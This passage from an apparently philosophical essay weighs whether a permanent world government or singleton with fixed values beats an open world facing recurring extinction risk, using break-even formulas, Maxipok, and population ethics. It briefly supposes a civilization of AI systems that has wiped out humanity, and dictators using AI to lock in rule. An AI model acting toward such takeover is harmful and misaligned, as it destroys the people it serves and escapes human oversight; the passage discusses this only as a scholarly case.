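The original formula for existential and trajectory impact doesn't suit a recurring risk, because it treats a future that ends in catastrophe as worthless even if people lived well for 50 centuries first. MacAskill's comment *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* discusses a more suitable model, in which the value of humanity's future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration. People can therefore improve the future by making it longer or better. Over ten centuries, the world government adds 0.53 centuries of survival and loses the equivalent of 0.5 through lower quality.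 Over 10,000 centuries, it adds 9,901 and loses 500.

Founding the government may also be dangerous. If the transition carries a 10% risk, a government of 95% quality doesn't overtake the open world until the 31st century. That delay is negligible over 10,000 centuries, but it matters a great deal if the hazard or the government might not stay the same for 3,000 years.

A residual hazard has a more lasting effect. If the singleton faces a constant 0.1% risk per century, it can expect to last 999 centuries, compared with the open world's 99, and break-even quality never falls below about 10%. If the risk is 0.5%, break-even quality never falls below about 50%. As a rough guide, a singleton that halves a constant hazard can lose up to half the value of each century and still break even, and one that cuts the hazard by 90% can lose up to nine-tenths.

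All this assumes that the singleton loses the same share of value in every century. If its fixed values also stop progress, the loss will grow as the open world improves. *High risk, low reward* gives the total value of an open world in which the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one:

v × (1 − h)/h²

Here v is the value of the present century and h is the hazard. At a hazard of 1%, the open world's total is worth 9,900 centuries at today's value, although humanity survives for only 99 full centuries on average. A perfectly safe singleton that stayed at today's level would need 9,900 centuries to match the open world's total. If the Nth century were worth N² times as much as the present one, the singleton would need almost two million.

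### How low break-even quality can fall

The 1% figure for 10,000 centuries also assumes we are certain that the open world stays dangerous. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that its hazard is zero and a 90% chance that it is 1% per century forever. Its expected future over 10,000 centuries is then 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 99, or about 1,089 centuries. Break-even quality rises from 1% to 11%. It cannot fall below 10%, however many centuries we count.

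In general, when the future is long enough, the centuries that people live through before an eventual extinction make up a negligible share of the total. Break-even quality then approaches a simple ratio:

p_o / ((1 − q) × p_s)

Suppose the open world has a 50% chance of lasting indefinitely (p_o), the transition to a singleton carries a 10% risk (q), and the singleton has an 80% chance once founded (p_s). The singleton's overall chance is then 72%, so it breaks even if its future is 50/72, or about 69%, as good as the open world's. On these figures, accepting a 5% loss in quality would be reasonable, but accepting a 40% loss would not.

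| Open world's chance of lasting | Singleton's overall chance: 54% | 72% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| 50% | 93% | 69% | 56% |
| 81% | 150% | 113% | 90% |

The table gives break-even qualities. Where these exceed 100%, the singleton is less likely to last than the open world, so its values would have to be better to compensate.

How much worse the locked-in values may be depends mostly on the open world's chance of lasting. Someone who puts that chance at 1% can accept nearly any world worth living in, while someone who puts it at 50% should be about as careful about the singleton's values as about its safety. Both figures are estimates of something nobody has observed, though Shulman's forecast, described earlier, is closer to 50%. The argument that survival justifies very bad values therefore depends on strong confidence that the open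 world is doomed, which a high estimate of this century's hazard does not justify by itself.

Founders would also be uncertain how good the resulting world would be, so the break-even quality applies to the probability-weighted average of the possible results. If a singleton has a 90% chance of being 95% as good as the open world and a 10% chance of being as bad as the open world is good, its expected quality is 75.5%, which is above a break-even quality of 69%. If the bad result is three times as bad, the expected quality falls to 55.5%, which is below it. A founder who considers only the intended values will overestimate what the singleton is worth.

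### What counts as a drastic loss

Under Maxipok, a permanent loss of quality matters only if it is drastic. *Against Maxipok* describes a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. Greaves (2023) deliberately leaves the threshold vague in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggesting a loss of 90% but adding that 50% would also be reasonable.

Whether a singleton is acceptable under maxipok can depend on how large a loss counts as drastic. A singleton that is 30% as good as the open world loses 70% of the value, so it is acceptable if only losses above 90% are drastic, but a catastrophe if losses above 50% are. If the open world has a 50% chance of lasting and the singleton has a 72% chance, the singleton is much worse in expected value. Its expected value is 0.72 × 30%, or about 22% of the value of an open world that lasts, compared with 50% for the open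 world.

People also disagree about whether to measure the loss as a share of potential or of expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say it isn't, because people have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent extinction. But if humanity escaped and recovered, the loss of potential would not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

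Greaves considers several ways to keep the word "potential". If it means the value of the best future still possible, then a takeover by a regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not count as a catastrophe, because the best future would remain possible. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even an extinct species could in principle reappear through a quantum fluctuation. Defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can would exclude the wrong cases, because a lasting dictatorship is frightening precisely when nobody expects humanity to act well. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

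The choice of comparison matters a great deal for a singleton, because its founders might be comparing it with an open world that has poor prospects. Suppose a perfectly safe singleton would last 10,000 centuries at 5% of full value, while an open world would have full value but face a constant 1% hazard per century. Compared with 10,000 centuries at full value, the singleton loses 95%, which is drastic by either threshold. But it is still worth 500 full-value centuries, about five times the 99 expected from the open world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event after which expected value is much higher an "existential eucatastrophe". Founding this singleton could therefore count as either a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, depending on the comparison.

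Suppose a loss is drastic if it exceeds a share *a* of expected value. Founding a singleton is then a catastrophe only when its quality is below (1 − *a*) × break-even quality. The limits are very low when the open world has little chance of lasting.

| Open world's prospects | Break-even quality | Catastrophe if drastic means losing over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% hazard for 10,000 centuries | 1% | Quality below 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
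| The same, but with a 10% chance of no hazard | 11% | Below 5.4% | Below 1.1% |
| 50% chance of lasting, against the singleton's 72% | 69% | Below 35% | Below 7% |

On this reading, maxipok permits every singleton that maximizing expected value would permit, along with many that it would rule out. In the last row, a singleton at 40% quality does not count as a drastic loss under either test, even though founding it lowers the expected value of the future by 42%.

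Small losses can also add up without any one of them being drastic. Suppose a world authority repeatedly asks for new powers, and each grant slightly reduces the risk but permanently removes 5% of the remaining value. Someone following maxipok would approve every grant if they judged each one separately. After 14 grants, more than half the value per century would be gone, and after 45, more than 90%. People could avoid this by measuring the total loss from the beginning, but maxipok would then forbid the grant that made the total drastic while permitting all the earlier ones, each of which removed more value.

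A chance of escape, by contrast, raises a regime's expected quality. If a regime at 5% quality has a 6% chance of giving way early to a world as good and as safe as the open one, its expected quality is nearly 11%, just enough to keep the expected loss below 90%. This gives founders a reason to exaggerate how easily later generations could change the regime. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else can reasonably keep hoping to overthrow it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, whether or not people ever discover that their hope was false.

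### Survival at any quality

The survival-only rule sets no minimum quality. If a singleton is even slightly more likely to survive, the rule accepts it at 95% quality, at 1%, or with lives so bad that it would be better if nobody existed. If the open world is worth living in, that last case is below break-even quality however long the singleton lasts, because each extra century makes the total worse.

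MacAskill and Assadi describe a future of this kind, "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings whose very long lives are full of excruciating suffering. They imagine a technology that would either end civilization painlessly before this future began or make it ten times larger. They find it at least fairly plausible that the larger future would be ten times as bad. If so, using the technology would be worthwhile when the chance of a painless end was above 90%. Someone following the survival-only rule would refuse even at 99.99%, because the technology could only reduce the chance of survival.

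A lock-in rules out the improvement that defenders of the rule might hope for if humanity survives. That hope is reasonable for an open world, or for a singleton whose citizens can change its values. Greaves also notes that people who care much more about preventing suffering than about increasing happiness may doubt that early extinction would be bad. They would reject the rule even for less extreme futures.

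MacAskill and Assadi point out that Max-PS, the related rule that counts AI systems as survivors, would give no reason to work on AI alignment, which was Ord's highest priority in *The Precipice*. Under Max-PS, a civilization of AI systems that had wiped out humanity could be an ideal singleton. The survival-only rule would reject that civilization, but only because humanity would be gone, regardless of the AI systems' values.

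### Choosing a horizon

The survival-only rule has another problem if neither world can last forever. In the earlier example, the hazard stays at 1% in the open world and 0.01% under the singleton, so both have zero chance of lasting forever and the rule cannot rank them by that chance.

We could compare humanity's chances of surviving until a chosen date under a singleton and in an open world, but the answer may depend on the date. With a 10% transition risk, the singleton gives the better chance only after the first thousand years, so someone who cares about just those years would keep the world open, but would choose the singleton if they looked slightly further ahead.

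One obvious date is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The open world's chance of surviving until then is about one in 10^43,648, compared with one in 10^434 for the singleton. The rule would favor the singleton even if it brought permanent misery, although humanity would almost certainly die out long before that date in either case.

Another solution is to prefer the world whose chance of survival is higher at every date after some point. This favours the singleton here, but it cannot rank every pair of worlds. If one world faced a 1% risk of extinction in centuries 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and the other faced the same risk in centuries 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on, neither would stay more likely to survive from any date onward. Ranking worlds by expected lifespan would also favour the singleton in the original pair. But anyone who adopts this rule cares how many centuries people live through,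 and would find it hard to explain why the quality of those centuries should count for nothing.

Expected value has trouble with the opposite case, in which a singleton might last forever. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, permanently ending all risk has infinite value, so break-even quality would be zero and any singleton with positive value would beat a doomed open world. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of founding one would be enough. Thorstad gives several reasons to distrust such conclusions. Humanity can reach only a finite amount of space, which may limit how much value it can create. Expected value also has a well-known problem of letting tiny chances of enormous gains decide everything, and theorists have not agreed on how to compare infinite values. It is safer to use a long but finite horizon and check whether the verdict changes with its length.

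### The rules on the same cases

Another rule, with a quality floor, chooses the world with the best chance of survival among those that meet a minimum standard, such as 80% of the open world's value per century. The table applies all four rules to five singletons. The fourth singleton has a 72% chance of lasting, and the others are perfectly safe.

| Open world and singleton | Survival-only rule | Maxipok | Floor at 80% | Expected value |
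|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk this century only; quality 95% | Singleton | Singleton | Singleton | Open world |
| 1% risk for 10,000 centuries; quality 95% | Singleton | Singleton | Singleton | Singleton |
| 1% risk for 10,000 centuries; quality 5% | Singleton | Depends on what the loss is a share of | Open world | Singleton |
| 50% chance of lasting; quality 60% | Singleton | Singleton | Open world | Open world |
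| 1% risk for 10,000 centuries; quality −5% | Singleton | Open world | Open world | Open world |

The rules give the same answer only when the singleton is both much safer and nearly as good. Moving the floor to 97% would rule out the world governments in both the first and second rows, which is right for the first but wrong for the second if judged by expected value. No fixed floor gets both right, because the two governments have the same quality and differ only in how long the danger would have lasted.

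A floor also creates an abrupt cutoff. An 80% floor rules out a singleton at 79% quality that would last 10,000 centuries, but allows one at 81% that is only slightly safer than the open world. However, a floor agreed in advance would limit the damage from exaggerated claims about the open world's danger. Anyone who wants to found a singleton has a motive to make such claims, because break-even quality can fall from 69% to 1% if people become convinced that the open world is doomed. Supporters of a floor must decide whether this protection is worth occasionally losing a very long future.

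### When recurring risk supports maxipok

If the risk recurs, the world government becomes an example of maxipok working well rather than an objection to it. Suppose the open world almost certainly faces a 1% risk every century, and the government almost certainly removes it. A permanent 5% loss is then small by comparison, and maxipok and expected value both recommend the government once we count ten or more centuries. MacAskill and Assadi's example is therefore a weaker objection for someone who already believes that the danger is permanent.

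But maxipok gets this right only by luck, because its recommendation doesn't depend on break-even quality. The government is worth founding because 95% is above break-even quality, and maxipok would still recommend it if break-even quality were 99%. If the open world has a 50% chance of lasting and the singleton has a 72% chance, maxipok would allow a 40% loss of value, although the singleton's better chance of survival justifies a loss of at most about 31%. So recurring risk supports maxipok only if the singleton's survival advantage is very large or the loss of value is small.

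Maxipok can lead its followers to the opposite mistake if they measure loss against the best possible future. With a 1% hazard per century over 10,000 centuries, they would reject the singleton at 5% quality in favour of an open world whose chance of lasting that long is about two in 10^44. Measuring loss against expected value could fix this, but it requires estimating the hazard and the quality of both worlds. With those estimates, it would be simpler to compare expected values directly.

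Ignoring ordinary losses can also lead founders to choose the worse of two designs for a singleton. Suppose one has a 90% chance of lasting and is 50% as good as an open world, while the other has an 80% chance and is 90% as good. If drastic means losing more than 90%, founders following maxipok would choose the first, although its expected value is 45%, compared with 72% for the second. Expected value here is the chance of lasting multiplied by quality, so raising either by a tenth is worth the same, and founders should work on whichever is easier to improve. MacAskill and Assadi recommend something similar in place of maxipok: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur".

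Maxipok may still be useful for cooperation, since rival powers can agree on survival much more easily than on what makes a future good. That is a reason to use it for treaties on weapons or dangerous experiments, which don't change any power's values. The same reason doesn't apply to a singleton with permanent values, because its founders have to decide what a good future is for everyone who comes later.

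## Whether a long, poor future is worth more than a short, good one

Calling a singleton 60% as good as an open world is a value judgment, and no estimate of hazards can show whether it is right. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) uses gambles to define such figures. A singleton is 60% as good if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the open world's future and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the certain singleton is better than that gamble should rate it above 60%.

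### All-or-nothing futures

Maxipok would be a much better rule if middling figures like 60% almost never came up. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce a future in between. If so, we can improve our prospects only by making a high-value future more likely, as maxipok recommends. Bostrom made the weaker claim that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures divide this way.

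A permanent dictatorship seems to be an obvious counterexample to Dichotomy. The dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. But Dichotomy has three serious defences, each with different consequences for a singleton with mediocre values.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. A civilization that achieved 1% of what was possible might later achieve 90%.

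One argument for convergence is that in a very rich future, most resources could go to moral causes even if people's moral concern is weak. People benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but a moral cause may benefit as much from the last dollar as from the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. Someone with $1,000 spends it all on themselves. Someone with $1 million still spends only $1,000 on themselves and gives the other 99.9% to moral causes.

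MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires, like wanting to live as long as possible, have no such limit. Moral causes can also be mistaken, and a rich civilization might spend its wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change their mind.

One reader argued that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right could come to agree by pooling their evidence. This wouldn't work for people with fixed aims, since no evidence will settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

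If civilizations tend to improve, a singleton that locks in mediocre values stops the improvement, and a world that could have risen from 1% to 90% stays at 1%. Such a tendency would therefore support an open world, or a singleton whose citizens can revise its values.

There may be a limit to how good a future can be, and many futures may come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with very little human or animal suffering. Hardly anyone would give up this future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

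One way to limit the value of the future is to set V = tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing and V, the value of the future, can never exceed 1. If W is 3, V is 0.995. If a singleton halves W to 1.5, V falls only to 0.905, a loss of about 9%. The limit therefore makes a singleton's mediocre values seem much less harmful, but it also reduces the benefit of lasting longer. An open world that has reached a W of 3 would gain only 0.5% by doubling its total wellbeing. If the limit is low enough to make a singleton's mediocre values acceptable, a short, good future may already be close to it.

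MacAskill and Assadi also object that the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to get near it, but high enough that humanity is not near it already. They add that if the value of the universe also includes ancient societies and alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so the limit makes little difference to what we should do.

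Suffering seems to have no matching limit, as the infernotopia example suggests. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If one solar system of happy people is nearly as good as a future can get, then filling every system with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. One reader thought such a future very unlikely unless somebody created the suffering as a threat, because people whose lives were that bad could end them. However, a singleton could prevent them from doing so.

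Even if value has no limit, the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to them matter. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by supposing that other good uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best ones.

The evidence is mixed on how much better the best possible experiences are than ordinary good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people also don't seem to think that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had.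 If they did, they would give up ten years of the best they have had for a slightly better than one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible. Still, humans didn't evolve to be happy, so other beings might have experiences better than any we can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

If this defence is right, a mediocre singleton loses almost all the value the future could have had. At a thousandth of full value, 10,000 centuries are worth only ten centuries at full value. An open world with a constant 1% hazard per century lasts 99 centuries on average, so its expected value is higher if it has more than about a 10% chance of discovering the best uses and devoting itself to them. If its chance is lower, the singleton has the higher expected value, though both worlds fall far short of what was possible.

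### Divided resources and uncertain values

MacAskill and Assadi also have two general objections to Dichotomy. One is that different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may use their resources well. The future could then have any value from zero to the maximum, depending on how much the better groups control. This holds even if the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest.

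A reader replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups could have the opposite effect. The differences between groups would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same value, and surviving until space is divided would matter most. The objection is therefore strongest when a few large groups divide space.

A mediocre singleton could also achieve far more value by sharing its resources. Suppose it would achieve only 0.1% of the possible value by following its own values, but it leaves a tenth of its resources to people who would use them in the best way. The total would then rise to about 10%. Tolerating other people's projects could therefore matter far more than slightly improving the founders' own values.

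The other objection is that if we give some credence to Dichotomy and some to views on which value varies smoothly, middling futures remain likely overall. A defender can answer that we should act as if Dichotomy were true, because the best futures would then be so much better that more is at stake. MacAskill and Assadi think this argument proves too much. If a view on which the best uses are 1,000 times better deserves extra weight, a view on which they are 100,000 times better deserves more, and one on which they are ten billion times better would outweigh both. Unless credence falls as quickly as the claimed stakes rise, the argument always favors the view with the highest claimed stakes.

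These objections seem strong enough to reject Dichotomy as a general assumption. A singleton's founders would then need to estimate how good its values are, rather than assume that anything short of catastrophe is good enough.

### The case for quality

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors:

value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating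 the risk.

But these figures cover the risk in a single century. If the risk recurs, the chance of surviving over the long run matters more. If that chance is 1% and Flourishing is still 10%, ensuring survival adds 9.9% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the surviving futures adds only 0.9%. MacAskill's case for quality therefore depends on the risk falling, which would undermine the argument for a singleton.

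MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly directed, so its future is probably worse than average. This should worry anyone who would found a singleton in an emergency, since the people of that same badly coordinated world would choose the singleton's permanent values. He concedes that it may be harder to improve good futures than to prevent catastrophes, and regards this as the strongest argument against his view.

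**A narrow target.** Flourishing could be as low as 10% because one serious mistake may spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Modern farming keeps tens of billions of animals in misery each year. A rich and peaceful future could make comparable mistakes about:

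- whether digital minds have rights, and which ones
- what makes a life go well
- how many people there should be, and how long they should live
- who gets the resources of space

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of one of the essays, explains the difficulty by treating value as the product of many factors. A future that scores 90% on each of ten factors has only 35% of the best possible value. A future that scores 100% on nine factors and zero on the tenth has no value, although its average score is also 90%.

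If a single world authority has fixed values, any mistake in them that its founders cannot see is permanent. An authority founded in almost any earlier century would probably have preserved slavery or something like it, and its founders would have thought their values were good.

A sceptic can question whether the factors multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, because it means preferring a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. People who reject that gamble may be right that a free and prosperous world already has most of the value of the best possible future.

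The quality of the institutions we choose today would matter less if their effects faded over time, as some critics expect. But a permanent world authority would, by design, make the effects of its founders' choices last.

Even temporary power can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for 10 years, uses them to gain another 20, and within that time acquires AI that can enforce the regime indefinitely. The structure of the first global government and the first laws on digital minds could have effects that last as long. Founders who describe a world authority as provisional may therefore need to choose its rules almost as carefully as if it were permanent.

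### Whether bad lock-ins are already catastrophes

A defender of maxipok can accept most of this. A forum commenter suggested that most harmful lock-ins are already existential catastrophes, and offered this as a weaker, more plausible form of Dichotomy than the one MacAskill and Assadi attacked. If the commenter is right, following maxipok already means trying to prevent most harmful lock-ins. The commenter admitted exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

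The idea that value is a product of many factors supports this reply. If a singleton's fixed values score 55% on each of four factors, it achieves only 9% of the best possible value. A world government that loses just 5% would then be rare.

The commenter compares a locked-in world with the world that would exist without the lock-in, which may not be very good either. If MacAskill is right that a surviving civilization would achieve about 10% of the best feasible value by default, a singleton that achieves 8% is 80% as good as the open world. That is not a catastrophe by the commenter's standard, and it could exceed a break-even quality of 69%. Pessimism about how well free societies will use the future therefore strengthens the case for a mediocre singleton. The main reply is that only people in an open world can still work to raise the value their civilization achieves.

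### Futures worse than nothing

So far the singleton's world has been worth something. If it is worse than nothing, the singleton's stability becomes its worst feature.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that totalitarianism probably wouldn't cause extinction, since even in Cambodia 75% of the population survived three years of Khmer Rouge rule. But he added that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction."

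Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admitted that the figures involved a lot of guesswork, but they imply that uniting the world makes lasting totalitarianism 250 times as likely as leaving it divided.

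Suppose a singleton will be 95% as good as an open world if things go well, but may instead become permanently totalitarian. Its expected quality then depends on how bad permanent totalitarianism would be compared with how good the open world is.

| Chance of permanent totalitarianism | As bad as the open world is good | 4 times as bad | 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 90% | 84% |
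| 5% | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| 25% | 46% | −29% | −179% |

The larger multiples are plausible. MacAskill estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as comparable goods. If Caplan's 25% is right, a singleton would then be worse than extinction on average, however long it lasted. This calculation treats all of the 25% as permanent, but Caplan's estimate includes regimes that last only 1,000 years, so the true figures should be less extreme.

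In a 2008 blog post for Econlib, Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be paving the way for totalitarianism, which he saw as a greater threat. His chapter allows that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thought people tend to exaggerate such dangers and underrate inaction.

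Even a permanent tyranny might not be worse than extinction. Caplan suggested that drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that a totalitarian government would need little violence. Their lives might be quite good if wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences or of getting what one wants, but nearly worthless if it also requires knowledge, friendship or autonomy.

The answer could also depend on animals. According to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, the extinction of all life on Earth could be good if suffering in nature makes the present world bad overall and the world would otherwise stay as it is. A singleton could keep the world as it is by preserving nature unchanged.

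Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures against one risk can increase another. A single world authority could have this effect, since the powers it uses to prevent extinction could also stop anyone from ending a regime that causes such suffering.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone calls locking humanity into astronomical suffering "literally the worst possible scenario" and thinks a catastrophe that ended civilization could sometimes be better. Stone suggests that a galactic government might include a back door that would allow such a catastrophe if the government failed to prevent that suffering.

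A back door for ending a singleton's rule could also be opened by mistake. Suppose a singleton would last 10,000 centuries, with a 90% chance of a good world and a 10% chance of one three times as bad as the good one is good. Without a back door, its expected value is 9,000 − 3,000, or 6,000 good centuries. A back door that always ended a hellish regime within a century would remove almost all of the 3,000 loss. But if someone might also open it in a good world, it improves the expected value only when the chance of that is below about one in 11,000 per century. Many of the dangers a singleton is meant to remove would also have to be rarer than this for the world to count as safe.

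It is also unclear who would control the back door. A regime cruel enough to justify using it would have every reason to disable it. A less drastic design would dissolve the authority without killing anyone, but this would bring back the extinction risks the authority was meant to reduce.

Cruelty could make the singleton less safe. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galactic civilization is to end suffering across the galaxy. A decent singleton would give people less reason to try, so the quality of life under it would affect its chance of survival.

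### A comparison across population ethics

Whether a long, poor future can outweigh a short, good one also depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose that in each of two futures, ten billion people live in every century, and each person lives for one century. On the wellbeing scale used here, a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

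- **Short and good:** 100 centuries, with every life at 80.
- **Long and poor:** 10,000 centuries, with every life at 1, barely worth living.

On the **total view**, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The short future contains a trillion people with a total wellbeing of 80 trillion. The long one contains 100 trillion people with a total wellbeing of 100 trillion, so it is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. A long-lasting singleton could produce that larger population by spreading it over time.

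But on the total view, people count equally wherever they live, so the size of a future population matters as much as how long it lasts. MacAskill notes that a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to the solar system. If an open world settled a million star systems for one century, it could contain more good lives than a singleton that kept everyone on Earth for 10,000 centuries. Someone who accepts a poor singleton for the sake of total wellbeing should therefore be very reluctant to accept one that forbids settlement.

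On the **average view**, only the average wellbeing per person matters, so the short future is better by 80 to 1. Even a single century at 81 would be better than 10,000 centuries at 80, which makes this view a poor basis for caring about long-run survival.

On the **critical-level view**, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and subtracts value if its welfare is below that level. With a critical level of 5, the short future is worth 75 × 1 trillion, or 75 trillion, and the long one is worth −4 × 100 trillion, or −400 trillion. The long future is then worse than extinction, even though every life in it is worth living. Any critical level above about 0.2 would make the short future better than the long one.

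This view has its own unwelcome result, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level is 5, adding 100 people with lives at 4 subtracts 100 from total value, while adding one person in agony at −50 subtracts only 55. The view therefore ranks creating the person in agony as better.

On the **variable-value view**, value depends on some combination of total and average wellbeing. For example, we could multiply average wellbeing by n/(1 + n/100), where n is the number of centuries. This factor grows with n but never exceeds 100, so each additional good century adds less value than the one before. The short future is then worth 4,000 and the long one only 99.

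**Person-affecting views** hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Jan Narveson argued that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. The choice between an open world and a singleton would change who meets and has children, so within a few generations the two worlds would contain entirely different people. On a simple version of the view, only the people alive at the time of the choice count.

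The table shows how each view would rank the two futures, and what each implies about adding one more century to the short future.

| View | Better future | One more century at 80 | One more century at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Long and poor | Better | Better |
| Average | Short and good | No change | Worse |
| Critical level of 5 | Short and good | Better | Worse |
| Variable value | Short and good | Better | Worse |
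| Person-affecting, present people only | Short and good | No change | No change |

Of the five views, only the total view implies that an extra century of barely good lives counts in a singleton's favour. On the critical-level and variable-value views, extra time also counts, but only if the lives are good enough.

The simple person-affecting view also makes the danger of founding the singleton far more important than anything that happens later. Suppose people alive today would have a wellbeing of 80 in an open world, with a 1% risk of extinction. Under a singleton their wellbeing would be 5% lower, at 76, and the transition would carry a 10% risk of extinction. Their expected wellbeing is then 0.99 × 80, or about 79, in the open world and 0.9 × 76, or about 68, with the singleton. On this view, they should refuse the singleton even if it would protect humanity for a million years. Some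 versions add that creating miserable people is bad, although creating happy people is not good. On those versions, each new generation makes a lasting dystopia worse but does not make a lasting utopia better.

Someone unsure which view is right could weight each by their confidence in it. In the example, the long future is better by 20 trillion on the total view and worse by 475 trillion on the critical-level view. If a unit of wellbeing counts equally on both views, this person should choose the long future only if they are at least 96% confident in the total view. The 96% threshold depends on that assumption, and philosophers have not agreed on how to compare stakes between moral theories.
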